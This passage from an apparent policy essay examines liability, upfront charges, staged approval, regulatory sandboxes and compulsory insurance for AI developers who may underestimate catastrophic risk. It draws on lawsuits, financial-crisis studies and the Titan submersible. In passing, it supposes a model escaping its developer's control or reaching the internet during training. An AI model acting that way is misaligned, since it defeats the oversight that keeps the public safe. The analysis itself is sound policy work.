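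| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The Raine suit, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, a Senate hearing and letters from state attorneys general |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s | More suits, the same federal inquiry, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors and a new California law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI began estimating users' ages in order to apply extra protections | Seven more suits, and continuing pressure from regulators |

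None of these changes followed a verdict. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and, for some of them, was willing to treat the Character.AI app as a product. The ruling must have raised the company's estimate of what it might pay. Six months later the company stopped open-ended chats with minors, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

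OpenAI changed ChatGPT while denying that it had caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 reply to the suit, the company blamed his misuse of the product and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A company can doubt that it caused a death and still change its product because it expects more lawsuits. American rules of evidence also make such changes easier. In federal court, for example, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective.

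Suicidal thoughts are common enough that more lawsuits were likely whatever ChatGPT did. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its about 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Even if the chatbot helped most of them, some would die, and their families would find the conversations.

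The companies may also have changed their minds about the danger. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A complaint that quotes months of a teenager's chats is evidence about the product as well as a threat of damages, and outsiders can't tell which influenced OpenAI more. Not all the restrictions were permanent. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that it could now safely relax most of those limits.

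The Bendectin and implant-supplier cases are therefore clearer examples of liability changing what a firm did when it believed its product was safe. The chatbot cases show that AI developers will alter a profitable product within weeks of a lawsuit, but they don't show that the developers would have done so without pressure from regulators, senators and journalists.

### What reviews of deterrence have found

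These are individual cases, and researchers have long disagreed about how well tort law deters in general. Gary Schwartz reviewed the evidence field by field in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994) and concluded that tort law prevents a significant number of accidents, though it works less precisely than economists' models suggest.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found statistical studies of how product liability affected safety for only three products: small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines. None showed that liability had made the product measurably safer. Polinsky and Shavell argued that customers and regulators already press the makers of widely sold products to be careful, so liability may add too little safety to justify its legal costs.

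Some of the better evidence that liability does work comes from medicine. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five American states that capped certain malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 and found that preventable harm to hospital patients generally became more common afterwards (*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, 2022). Hospitals treat thousands of patients and receive claims every year, so they have many chances to learn what carelessness costs them.

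Individuals may respond less to liability than organisations do. In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Jonathan Cardi, Randall Penfield and Albert Yoon asked about 700 law students how likely they would be to do risky things. The threat of a civil suit made little difference to their answers, but the threat of criminal punishment made the students more cautious. The questions were hypothetical, and a company with a legal department would probably pay more attention to a lawsuit than a student would.

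Liability can even encourage invention. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, in which large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also tended to do more research and development. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment. Their paper *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) examines leading device makers. After lawsuits over one type of device, both the firms sued and others selling that type introduced fewer new products but did not file fewer patents.

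None of this work distinguishes firms that underestimated a danger from firms that judged it correctly. Most of it also concerns cars, medicine and consumer products, where accidents are frequent enough for firms to know roughly what claims will cost. It is therefore weak evidence about an AI developer whose worst possible accident has never happened.

### Bankers who bought houses

The 2008 financial crisis is a useful example, from outside tort law, of how people behave when they are exposed to a loss they don't expect. Before the crisis, American banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later assumed that the bankers had known house prices would collapse and kept going because others would bear the losses. If so, making the bankers bear the losses would have made them more careful.

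Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes. They used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to pick 400 mid-level managers who traded or issued mortgage securities, and compared them with 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. Public records showed when each person had bought and sold homes between 2000 and 2010.

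If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold houses between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. In 2005 they bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of about 12 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for how many already owned several homes, the managers' rate was clearly higher than the analysts', but the difference from the lawyers could have been due to chance. The managers were no quicker to sell before the crash than either group.

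The managers' housing portfolios also returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' over the decade, partly because of when and where the managers bought and sold. Managers who sold mortgage securities, whom one might most suspect of knowing that the products were bad, did worse than those who invested in them.

This is good evidence that most of these managers did not expect a general fall in house prices. It doesn't show that they thought the riskiest mortgages were sound, since they did not hold such mortgages themselves. Cheng and colleagues also could not see every investment, so some managers might have bet against housing in other ways, though this was difficult and expensive. The study also doesn't establish why the managers were wrong. Their bonuses may have encouraged them to believe in the boom, or perhaps nobody could have predicted the crash from what the managers knew.

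### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

The banks' chief executives had more at stake. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined those of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers more than $900 million.

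More than three-quarters of the bank chief executives reported selling no shares in 2007 or 2008 as prices fell, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any of them using financial contracts to hedge against a fall. The executives' losses on shares averaged $31.5 million, with a median of $5.1 million, not including losses on options.

Banks whose chief executives had the largest stakes did worse in the financial crisis, which suggests that having more to lose did not make the executives more careful. When a chief executive's gain or loss from a movement in the share price was one standard deviation larger than average, the bank's shares typically returned about 10 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these executives took risks that looked good for shareholders but turned out badly.

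Another explanation is that a large shareholding can encourage a bank chief to gamble, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while depositors, creditors and the government bear any further losses. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* sets out the rival view that pay schemes led bank executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. Executives could also have profited before the crash. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion.

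The bonuses explain why an executive might accept a known risk of collapse, but not why one who expected a collapse would keep hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank's shares. An executive who put the chance at 5 per cent, however, might rationally have kept the shares. The shareholdings suggest that bank chiefs thought a crash unlikely, but don't show how unlikely. Bank chiefs also didn't have to pay for all the harm they caused, so their shareholdings don't show how people who did would act.

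### The submersible *Titan*

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, risked his own life in his company's submersible, and no court could have threatened him with a greater loss. OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, and Rush was piloting the *Titan* when it imploded in June 2023, killing him and the four other people aboard.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) explains how little OceanGate knew about its vessel. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, but the middle of *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder. OceanGate tested two small models, which failed at 3,000 and 3,300 metres, short of the *Titanic*'s depth of about 3,800. It decided the models were unrepresentative, changed how it made the hull, and went straight to building a full-size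 one. It then tested the full-size hull under pressure four times, when normal engineering practice would have called for hundreds of cycles, and possibly thousands.

The company relied on sensors to make up for this. One system detected the sound of breaking fibres, so that the pilot could turn back before the hull failed. But surfacing and getting everyone out could take more than three and a half hours, and nobody had established that the warning would come that far ahead. Another system measured strain in the hull for engineers to study after each dive. In July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang as *Titan* surfaced, and four days later one strain gauge gave abnormal readings. OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly and kept using it.

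Rush had already reached the *Titanic* and come back, which probably made him more confident, but it should have done so only slightly. A hull with a constant one in 30 chance of failing on each dive would survive ten dives 71 per cent of the time. The Canadian investigators think each dive added damage, so *Titan*'s hull was probably also getting weaker, and a safe return could make the next dive look safer even though the risk had increased.

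Rush knew about the objections. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations after he criticised the hull. When the expedition leader Rob McCallum warned Rush that he might kill someone, Rush replied that he took such claims as "a serious personal insult". The US Coast Guard found that people had warned him repeatedly (Deliso, 2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). The Associated Press reported that he might have faced criminal charges if he had lived (*Final report released on submersible disaster that killed 5*, 2025).

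*Titan* is therefore an ambiguous example of an honest mistake. Rush may have ignored unwelcome evidence or accepted a danger most people would refuse. The Canadian investigators also found that OceanGate gave too much weight to savings it could measure and too little to their effect on safety. But Rush kept getting into the submersible, which is hard to explain unless he thought he would probably survive. The threat of larger damages would have added little to his incentive to protect his own life. An inspector with the power to keep *Titan* in port could have stopped the dive whatever Rush believed, but no inspector from Canada's transport department examined it.

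### From frequent harms to a catastrophe

Liability can change what a confident firm does when injuries are common and their cause is open to dispute, because the firm knows that some injured people will sue. This was true of Bendectin's maker and the implant suppliers, and is probably true of the chatbot companies. Liability has much less effect when the firm expects no injuries, because it then expects no lawsuits. The managers who bought houses in 2005 were wrong about house prices despite having every financial reason to be right.

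AI developers face both kinds of risk. A developer can expect claims over self-harm, defamation or bad medical advice every year, and liability should affect how it handles those risks even if it thinks most of the claims are unfounded. A developer that thinks its model could never help anyone make a biological weapon has no such regular claims to plan for. Lawsuits over everyday harms might still reduce the larger danger if the same safeguard helped with both, as better monitoring of conversations might. But age checks and parental controls, which the chatbot suits encouraged, would do little to stop a terrorist or a model that escaped its developer's control.

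The cases of the bankers and *Titan* don't show that exposure to loss never makes people careful. Investigators study disasters, and rarely document cases where an engineer worried about a hull and kept it ashore. The study of bank chiefs partly avoids this problem by including banks that survived, but all 95 went through the same crisis. None of the research shows how people with the same beliefs would have behaved if they had had nothing to lose, and they might have been even more reckless.

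The mortgage managers seem not to have expected a crash, but several leaders of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. If those statements reflect what they believe when they decide on a release, their *b* may be closer to 1 than the managers' was. None of these cases can provide a value for *b*, and none involves damages too large for any company to pay, which is one of the main difficulties with an AI catastrophe.

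### Developers' own reasons to be careful

Someone might object that AI developers hardly need liability to make them avoid a catastrophe, because one would ruin their business and might kill their staff and families along with everyone else. This objection extends Polinsky and Shavell's argument about customers to a much larger danger.

The objection has some force, but a developer that badly wants to avoid a catastrophe can still misjudge how likely one is. Rush misjudged the risk even though his own life was at stake on every dive.

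For smaller disasters, a developer's liability adds to its own losses. In the running example, suppose that causing $1 billion of harm would also cost the developer $500 million in lost business. A developer with a *b* of 0.5 would spend $4.5 million on precautions if it faced only the lost business, $18.3 million if it faced only liability, and $26.4 million if it faced both. The right amount is $32.2 million, assuming that competitors pick up the lost business, so the public doesn't lose it too. A developer with a *b* of 0.1 would still spend nothing, even if it faced both.

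An incident could also make a developer more careful without a court judgment. If a model got onto the internet during training when its developer thought it had blocked access, the developer might stop the training and tighten its controls because it now thought the danger was greater.

A developer could also pause in this way because it was worried about its reputation, regulators or lawsuits, so the pause would not prove that it had changed its mind about the danger. Some warnings do not lead to a pause at all. OceanGate kept diving after people aboard *Titan* heard the bang in July 2022.

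## Upfront charges and staged approval

A developer discounts damages because it will owe them only after an accident it doesn't expect. A regulator can avoid this problem by acting before the release, either by charging the developer for the risk or by deciding how widely the developer may release the system. Both approaches replace the developer's estimate of the danger with the regulator's, so they help only if the regulator's estimate is more accurate.

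### Paying for the risk instead of the harm

An upfront charge is a fee the developer pays before release, equal to the harm the regulator expects. Economists call it an ex-ante Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm bystanders. In the running example, the charge would be $1,000 million times the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm. A developer that took no precautions would pay $100 million, and each additional $13.9 million it spent on precautions would halve the charge.

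At any value of *b*, the cheapest option is to spend $32.2 million on precautions and pay a $20 million charge. Even if a developer thinks an accident is almost impossible, its precautions reduce a charge it is certain to face. Its total cost is $52.2 million, so it also keeps the $50 million system off the market. A start-up with $100 million can pay the charge in full, although it could never pay $1 billion in damages.

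The charge has to replace damages, because a developer that agreed with the regulator and owed both would spend $46.1 million on precautions and hold back a system worth $60 million. Victims could still recover their losses from the money raised. If the regulator's estimate is right, a hundred such releases would bring in $2 billion and cause two accidents, so the charges would just cover the harm.

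All this requires the regulator to see what precautions the developer has taken. Suppose it can't, so it charges every developer a flat $20 million, assuming they took proper care. Developers then gain nothing by spending on precautions, and the chance of harm stays at 10 per cent. Strict liability has an advantage here, because a careless developer should expect to pay more even if nobody inspects its work.

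Governments seldom charge for risk in this way. The law review article *Toward a Pigouvian State* reports that regulatory agencies typically have the legal authority to impose Pigouvian taxes but hardly ever use it. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* notes that earlier writers mostly preferred payment after the event, when a government knows more. It adds that timing wouldn't matter if everyone had perfect information, behaved rationally and could borrow or insure freely. A developer that underestimates the danger fails to meet at least one of those conditions.

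Developers may also see the charge as unfair. In 98 cases out of 100, the developer in the example would pay $20 million for an accident that never happened. In a 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues thought this could complicate enforcement.

### Releasing a system in two steps

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer makes a single release decision and that nobody learns anything from it. The May 2026 model by Guerreiro and colleagues adds a second period. In the first period, the developer can release its system to some users or to everyone, and the release may reveal how harmful the system is. In the second, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system. In the model, developers are more optimistic than society because the two start from different priors.

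Suppose, for example, that a system has 10 million potential users, each of whom would pay $5 per period to use it. If the system has a certain flaw, each user causes $100 of harm to other people per period. The regulator puts the chance of the flaw at 10 per cent and the developer puts it at 2 per cent, so *b* is 0.2. A full release for one period earns $50 million and risks $1 billion of harm, much like the running example with no precautions.

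In the model, a larger first release is more likely to reveal something about whether the flaw exists, but each extra user adds less to that chance than the one before. Suppose the chance is the square root of the share of potential users included, so that releasing to 1 per cent gives a 10 per cent chance of learning something and releasing to 25 per cent gives a 50 per cent chance. Suppose also that this evidence shows for certain whether the flaw exists, although Guerreiro and colleagues allow some doubt to remain.

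The regulator estimates that each user in the first period gains $5 of value and causes $10 of expected harm, a net cost of $5. Learning whether the system is sound is worth $45 million, because there is a 90 per cent chance that it is sound and can earn $50 million in the second period. If the first release reveals nothing, the system remains too risky to release. The best trial has 2.0 million users and a 45 per cent chance of showing whether the system is sound, and it leaves the public $10.1 million better off.

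Under strict liability, a developer that shares the regulator's beliefs makes the same calculation and so chooses 2.0 million users, as the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that in their model such a developer's choices always match the regulator's, for both testing and release.

When the developer and regulator disagree about expected harm, the developer's expected profit exceeds the regulator's estimate of society's benefit by the difference in expected harm per user times the number of users. In the example, the regulator expects each user to cause $10 of harm and the developer expects $2, so the gap for a full release is $8 times 10 million, or $80 million. The developer expects to make $30 million in the first period, while the regulator expects the public to lose $50 million. The developer skips the trial and releases to everyone. By the regulator's estimate, the public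 loses $5 million over the two periods, even though the developer will withdraw the system if the flaw appears.

Mild optimism does more harm here than it did for precautions. A developer with a *b* of 0.8 would still run a trial, but with 5.9 million users, and the public's expected benefit would fall from $10.1 million to $5.1 million.

### Why the charge needs correcting

Suppose the regulator replaces liability with an upfront charge of $10 per user in the first period. In the second period, the charge is zero if everyone has learned that the system is sound, $100 per user if they have learned that it has the flaw, and $10 per user if nobody knows. The developer will then make the right decision in the second period whatever it believed at the start.

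The second-period charge works without correction because this developer suffers none of the harm itself. If it did, it would also weigh its own loss, using its own estimate. In the running example, suppose an accident would destroy $500 million of the developer's own property as well as doing $1 billion of harm to others. The right amount to spend on care is now $40.3 million. A developer with a *b* of 0.5 counts only half of its own possible loss, so under the ordinary charge it spends $36.7 million. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge as if the harm to others were $1.25 billion.

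In the first period, even a developer that suffers none of the harm runs a trial of the wrong size, because it and the regulator disagree about what a trial is worth. The regulator values an answer at $45 million. The developer values an answer at $49 million because it is 98 per cent sure that the news will be good. Under the $10 charge, it runs a trial with 2.4 million users instead of 2.0 million. Guerreiro and colleagues correct this with an extra charge, which in this example is $4 million times the chance that the trial gives an answer, or $1.8 million for a trial of the right size.

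The regulator must know what the developer believes to calculate either correction, but a developer that owes more for being optimistic will pretend to be worried. If the developer in the trial example claimed to agree with the regulator, it would avoid the extra charge and be about $1.9 million better off by its own estimate. Claiming to be more pessimistic than the regulator would get it a subsidy under the formula.

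A single charge for everyone won't work perfectly either. At $10.44 per user, the developer with a *b* of 0.2 would test on the right number of people, but one that agreed with the regulator would test on only 1.7 million. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best simple tax per user is set at a rate that suits developers on average.

They correctly conclude that upfront charges fail to give the best outcome, but the loss can be tiny. In the example, testing on 2.4 million people instead of 2.0 million costs the public about $80,000 out of $10.1 million. The loss is small because the developer and the regulator both think the system is probably sound, so they nearly agree about the value of finding out. The loss is larger when the harm is likely. Suppose the regulator sees a 50 per cent chance of a flaw that does $20 of harm per user, and *b* is still 0.2. The expected harm is the same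 as before, but the developer now tests on 2.0 million people when the regulator wants 0.6 million, and the benefit falls from $3.1 million to $1.1 million.

For a rare catastrophe, a developer that can't pay is the bigger problem. If the developer in the first example has no money except what users pay it, it can pay at most $5 per user, not $10. A trial of any size then costs it nothing, so it releases to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues find the same pattern in their model when taxes can't exceed revenue. A regulator could block any release until the developer had paid in full, but then the block, rather than the price, would be holding the developer back.

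### A cap that ignores what the developer thinks

Under staged approval, which Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, the regulator decides which releases to permit instead of putting a price on them. In the first period, it permits a full release if the benefit exceeds the harm it expects. Otherwise, it caps the release at the number of users that makes the best trial, which is 2.0 million in the example. In the second period, based on the trial's results, it either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

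An optimistic developer always wants at least as many users as the regulator does, so it will sell exactly as many licences as the cap allows, whether it puts the chance of the flaw at 2 per cent or at zero. The regulator therefore doesn't have to ask the developer what it believes. A charge, by contrast, influences a developer only through the developer's own weighing of costs and benefits, which depends on its beliefs.

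A tax can have the same effect if it jumps from zero to a very large amount. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that is zero if the developer releases to exactly the right number of users. At any other number, the developer owes all its revenue from the first release, plus as much as the most optimistic developer could hope to gain from what it learns. No developer would choose to pay that, so the tax works as a cap.

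Under negligence, liability also jumps at the standard of care, but a developer discounts that jump if it doubts there will be an accident. The jump in the tax applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, so even a developer that sees no danger will respond to it.

### When the regulator is the one who is wrong

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, so when they call staged approval "optimal", they mean that a regulator who trusts its own estimate couldn't do better. The next table shows how the developer with a *b* of 0.2 would behave under three rules, and what the public would gain if the true chance of the flaw were the regulator's 10 per cent or the developer's 2 per cent.

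| Rule | Users in the first period (millions) | Net benefit if the chance is 10% ($m) | Net benefit if the chance is 2% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10.0 | −5.0 | 79.0 |
| Upfront charge | 2.4 | 10.0 | 31.2 |
| Staged approval | 2.0 | 10.1 | 28.1 |

Staged approval beats strict liability by about $15 million if the regulator is right, but costs the public about $51 million if the developer is right. Nearly half of that loss comes from keeping 8 million people waiting in the first period. The rest arises because most trials reveal nothing, and the regulator then keeps the system off the market even though it is very probably sound. A real regulator could order another trial, which would recover some of the loss.

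If one of the two estimates is right, the cap does better than liability only if the regulator's has at least a 77 per cent chance of being the right one. At 77 per cent, though, a larger cap would do better than either the original cap or liability. A regulator that allowed for its own possible error would put the chance of a flaw at about 8 per cent and let 5.3 million people use the system first. So regulators who take developers' expertise seriously can still use staged approval, but they should set looser limits than the basic rule suggests.

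A regulator can also underestimate the risk. If it puts the chance of harm at 4 per cent, it expects $4 of harm and $5 of benefit per user, so it permits a full release at once. A developer that knew the true figure was 10 per cent would still run a trial under strict liability. Under approval alone it would have no reason to, because it earns $5 from every user and owes nothing for the harm. Keeping liability alongside approval gives some protection against an overconfident regulator, provided the developer's estimate is more accurate.

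Weil objects that approval requires officials to judge risks that experts still dispute, and the example shows that he is right. A regulator that sees a 4 per cent chance of the flaw permits a full release, while one that sees a 10 per cent chance permits only a fifth of it, so a legislature has to agree on the probability before it can agree on the rule. The model doesn't resolve this problem, because it takes society's estimate as given. Staged approval does make the final decision easier to agree on. People who start at 2 per cent and 10 per cent both want the system withdrawn if the trial finds the flaw and released if it doesn't. But they agree only because this trial is conclusive, and they would disagree again if the result were inconclusive.

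### Trials that go wrong

A trial is useful only if the regulator can act on what it reveals. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a release can't be reversed, the two steps become one, and the regulator should permit systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. In the example, it would permanently forbid a system that is 90 per cent likely to be sound. Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible release, because the developer can't recall the copies.

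The model also makes harm proportional to the number of users. That suits scams or bad advice, but one attacker could cause a catastrophe with a single account. A trial open to 2 million members of the public might include that attacker. Limiting it to a few hundred trusted organisations would probably keep the attacker out, but would also reveal less about what attackers would do. Even in the example, the regulator accepts about $20 million of expected harm during the trial, which somebody has to bear, in order to learn from it.

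Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the results. If only the developer saw them, it could hide the flaw and earn another $50 million in the second period. Strict liability would discourage this, because even an optimistic developer that had found the flaw would expect to pay $100 for every $5 it earned. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) consider a firm that can misreport its research but risks a fine if its product turns out to be harmful. They find that when victims can't sue, the public may be better off if the firm sees the results privately, because the threat of the fine partly replaces liability.

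### What approval leaves to the developer

In the May 2026 model, the developer has already built its system. In the 2024 version, the developer chooses how innovative to make the system, and more innovation brings more uncertainty about harm. When the developer has this choice, staged approval no longer gives the best outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, developers build systems that are too risky, even if they agree with the regulator about the danger.

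In the running example, suppose a developer has to build in its precautions from the start and owes nothing for harm. Its system is worth $90 million, and with $32.2 million of precautions it would leave the public $37.8 million better off. The regulator announces that it will reject anything less careful, but the developer spends only $5 million. The remaining expected harm is $78 million, so refusing the system now would cost the public $12 million, and the regulator approves it. A developer that foresees this needs to spend only a little over $2.1 million, enough to bring the expected harm just below $90 million, which leaves the public almost no benefit.

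A regulator that expects to deal with many developers has a reason to stand firm, since conceding to one encourages the others to seek concessions too. Strict liability would also help, though a developer with a *b* of 0.5 would still spend only $18.3 million on precautions.

Staged approval can also justify more innovative systems. In a numerical example from the 2024 paper, a planner that had to release a system to everyone at once would choose an innovation level of 0.16, and an unregulated developer would choose 0.6. A planner that could test the system first would choose 10.7, because it could withdraw the system if the test went badly.

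Weil also objects that approval gives a developer little reason to keep improving safety once it has permission. Similarly, in Henry and colleagues' model, a firm subject only to approval never withdraws its product, because it keeps earning money and bears none of the harm. Damages can make the firm withdraw at whatever point the regulator prefers, but they also discourage research. If the firm captures too little of its product's benefit, the best level of damages is zero. American law combines approval and liability for many medicines. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that Food and Drug Administration approval of a drug did not protect its maker from lawsuits under state law.

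In Henry and colleagues' model, the firm and the regulator see the same evidence and hold the same beliefs. A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator would withdraw its product too late. If the product earns $5 per user and a flaw could cause each user $100 of harm, the developer should withdraw it once the chance of a flaw passes 5 per cent. But if the developer's estimate is a fifth of the regulator's, it will carry on until the regulator's estimate reaches 25 per cent. Staged approval deals with this directly, because the regulator can order the withdrawal in the second stage.

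### Two models in which everyone starts with the same estimate

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) is much more favourable to charges and liability. Gans considers two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful once people use it. Under certain assumptions, a tax equal to the expected harm leads to the best choice of which technology people adopt and which one scientists work on. Banning the adoption of a harmful technology never does better than taxing it, and banning research on it does worse than banning its adoption.

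Gans then supposes that officials can tax only a technology that everyone knows to be harmful. Such a tax makes users and scientists move too readily to the untested rival, which may also be dangerous. Liability often does better, because anyone who adopts the rival must allow for the damages they might owe. This argument assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk. Optimists would give those damages less weight, and an untested technology leaves the most room for optimism.

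In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) also start both sides from the same estimate, but the developer then learns in private, and the regulator doesn't know what it learns or how quickly. They find that the policy that does best in the worst case combines a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge as development proceeds, and a hard limit on how far the developer can go. Without an extra charge for each step, a developer that discovers a serious problem has good reason to stop early. The limit guards against a developer that is just confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop.

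That kind of confidence can come simply from the absence of a disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit, the regulator's losses in such cases can be unbounded. If the regulator is also learning, the limit should loosen or tighten based on its own beliefs, not what the developer tells it.

The limit applies to how far development goes, which in AI could mean the amount of computing used to train a model. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can undo development, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. Stopping is still useful, because the next step may be more dangerous than the last. This describes successive AI models better than Guerreiro and colleagues' irreversible case, which has only one system to allow or forbid. Although the two papers explain the conflict between developer and regulator differently, both arrive at a limit on quantity that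 doesn't depend on what the developer says.

### Sandboxes, Mythos and Amodei's plan

Regulatory sandboxes, which regulators already run, resemble staged approval. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up the first one. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), it let financial firms test new products under supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. More than 50 regulators have since copied the idea, and Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

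Europe's use of sandboxes and bans resembles the policy Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, but less closely than they say. They would make a trial compulsory for any system the regulator considers too risky for a full release, whereas the AI Act requires governments to offer sandboxes but doesn't require developers to enter them. A voluntary scheme is least likely to reach the most optimistic developers, because a developer that is sure its system is safe expects to learn little from a supervised trial and would join mainly for the legal relief or the regulator's advice.

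Developers sometimes limit a release even when no rule requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider use. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would do this. In their model, an unregulated developer holds a trial only if it expects its own share of the harm from a full release to exceed what it would earn. A real company may also worry about its reputation or about harm to other people. Mythos therefore shows that a developer that takes the danger seriously may hold back, but not that an optimistic one would. Anthropic also decided for itself who got access and for how long.

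Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for rules that would bind every leading developer, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

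Outside testing followed by a power to block is close to staged approval, and it would restrain a developer whatever the developer's *b*. But Amodei's plan starts earlier. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, all the harm comes from users, so an unreleased system can't hurt anyone. A power to block training also covers a system that does damage while its developer is still building it or using it internally. The waiting period is cruder because its length doesn't depend on what the tests find. Waiting would help if evaluators learned something that could change the decision, but otherwise it would only postpone the risk.

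David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider capture a significant risk in AI regulation. Anthropic could pay for evaluators and wait 90 days more easily than a small competitor could. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's strongest models, and a developer worried about less cautious rivals has an honest reason to want the same limits on everyone.

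## Insurance and punitive damages

Like regulators, insurers and juries could supply a second estimate of the risk, and using either would keep liability in place. An insurer would estimate the risk if the law required developers to insure against the harm they might cause. A jury would do so if it could award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a harm that the developer can afford to pay for but that shows the same system could have caused a catastrophe.

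The case for compulsory insurance came out of an exchange in 2024. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treated tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI. It warned, among other things, that developers may misjudge the risk and press ahead regardless of their potential liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied that a legislature could require liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. This would bring in the insurer as "a more cautious decision-maker" and make developers pay for the risk as soon as they deploy a system.

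### From the insurer's estimate to the developer's precautions

To set the premium, the insurer examines the system and estimates the chance of harm. It multiplies that chance by the amount of cover, then adds overheads and profit. The developer owes the premium now, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If precautions lower the premium, the developer has a reason to take them even if it thinks they are pointless.

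In the running example, suppose the insurer agrees with the regulator, covers the full $1 billion and charges only what it expects to pay out. The premium then equals the upfront charge, so every developer spends $32.2 million on precautions and pays a $20 million premium, whatever its *b*.

An insurer loses its own money if it sets the premium too low, unlike a regulator that sets a charge. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, considers this an advantage of insurance over letting developers choose and pay private safety auditors.

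Real insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, typically aiming to pay 40 to 60 per cent of their premiums in claims (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). If the insurer in the example charges twice its expected claims, the developer will spend $46.1 million on precautions and $20 million on premiums. Because the total of $66.1 million exceeds the system's $60 million value, the developer would hold back a system that the regulator wants released. But if the insurer put the risk at half the regulator's figure, the same markup would exactly offset its mistake.

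### Why an optimist won't buy enough cover

A developer with a *b* of 0.5 that has taken proper care thinks a policy with a $20 million premium will pay out $10 million on average. It won't buy the policy unless it is very averse to large losses. A developer with only $200 million in assets has even less reason to buy, because it could never pay more than that in damages. Full cover would save it $4 million on average by the insurer's estimate and $2 million by its own, and the rest of the premium would protect its victims.

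Trout describes insurance markets in which anxious people buy cover and overconfident people don't, though he says it is unclear whether firms behave the same way. If they do, the developers that buy voluntary insurance would mostly be those that least need a second opinion on their risk. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), he says that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger.

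An insurance mandate also has to address self-insurance. Trout would bar "pure captives", which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Weil would let a developer go without a policy if its investors put up enough money to cover the risk. That would make sure victims got paid, but the second estimate of the risk would come from people who have already invested in the developer. Trout's rule is better if the aim is to correct developers' optimism about risk.

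### Do premiums reward precautions?

Insurance can also make developers less careful, because a fully insured developer no longer pays for the harm it does. It has a financial reason to take precautions only if they lower its premium.

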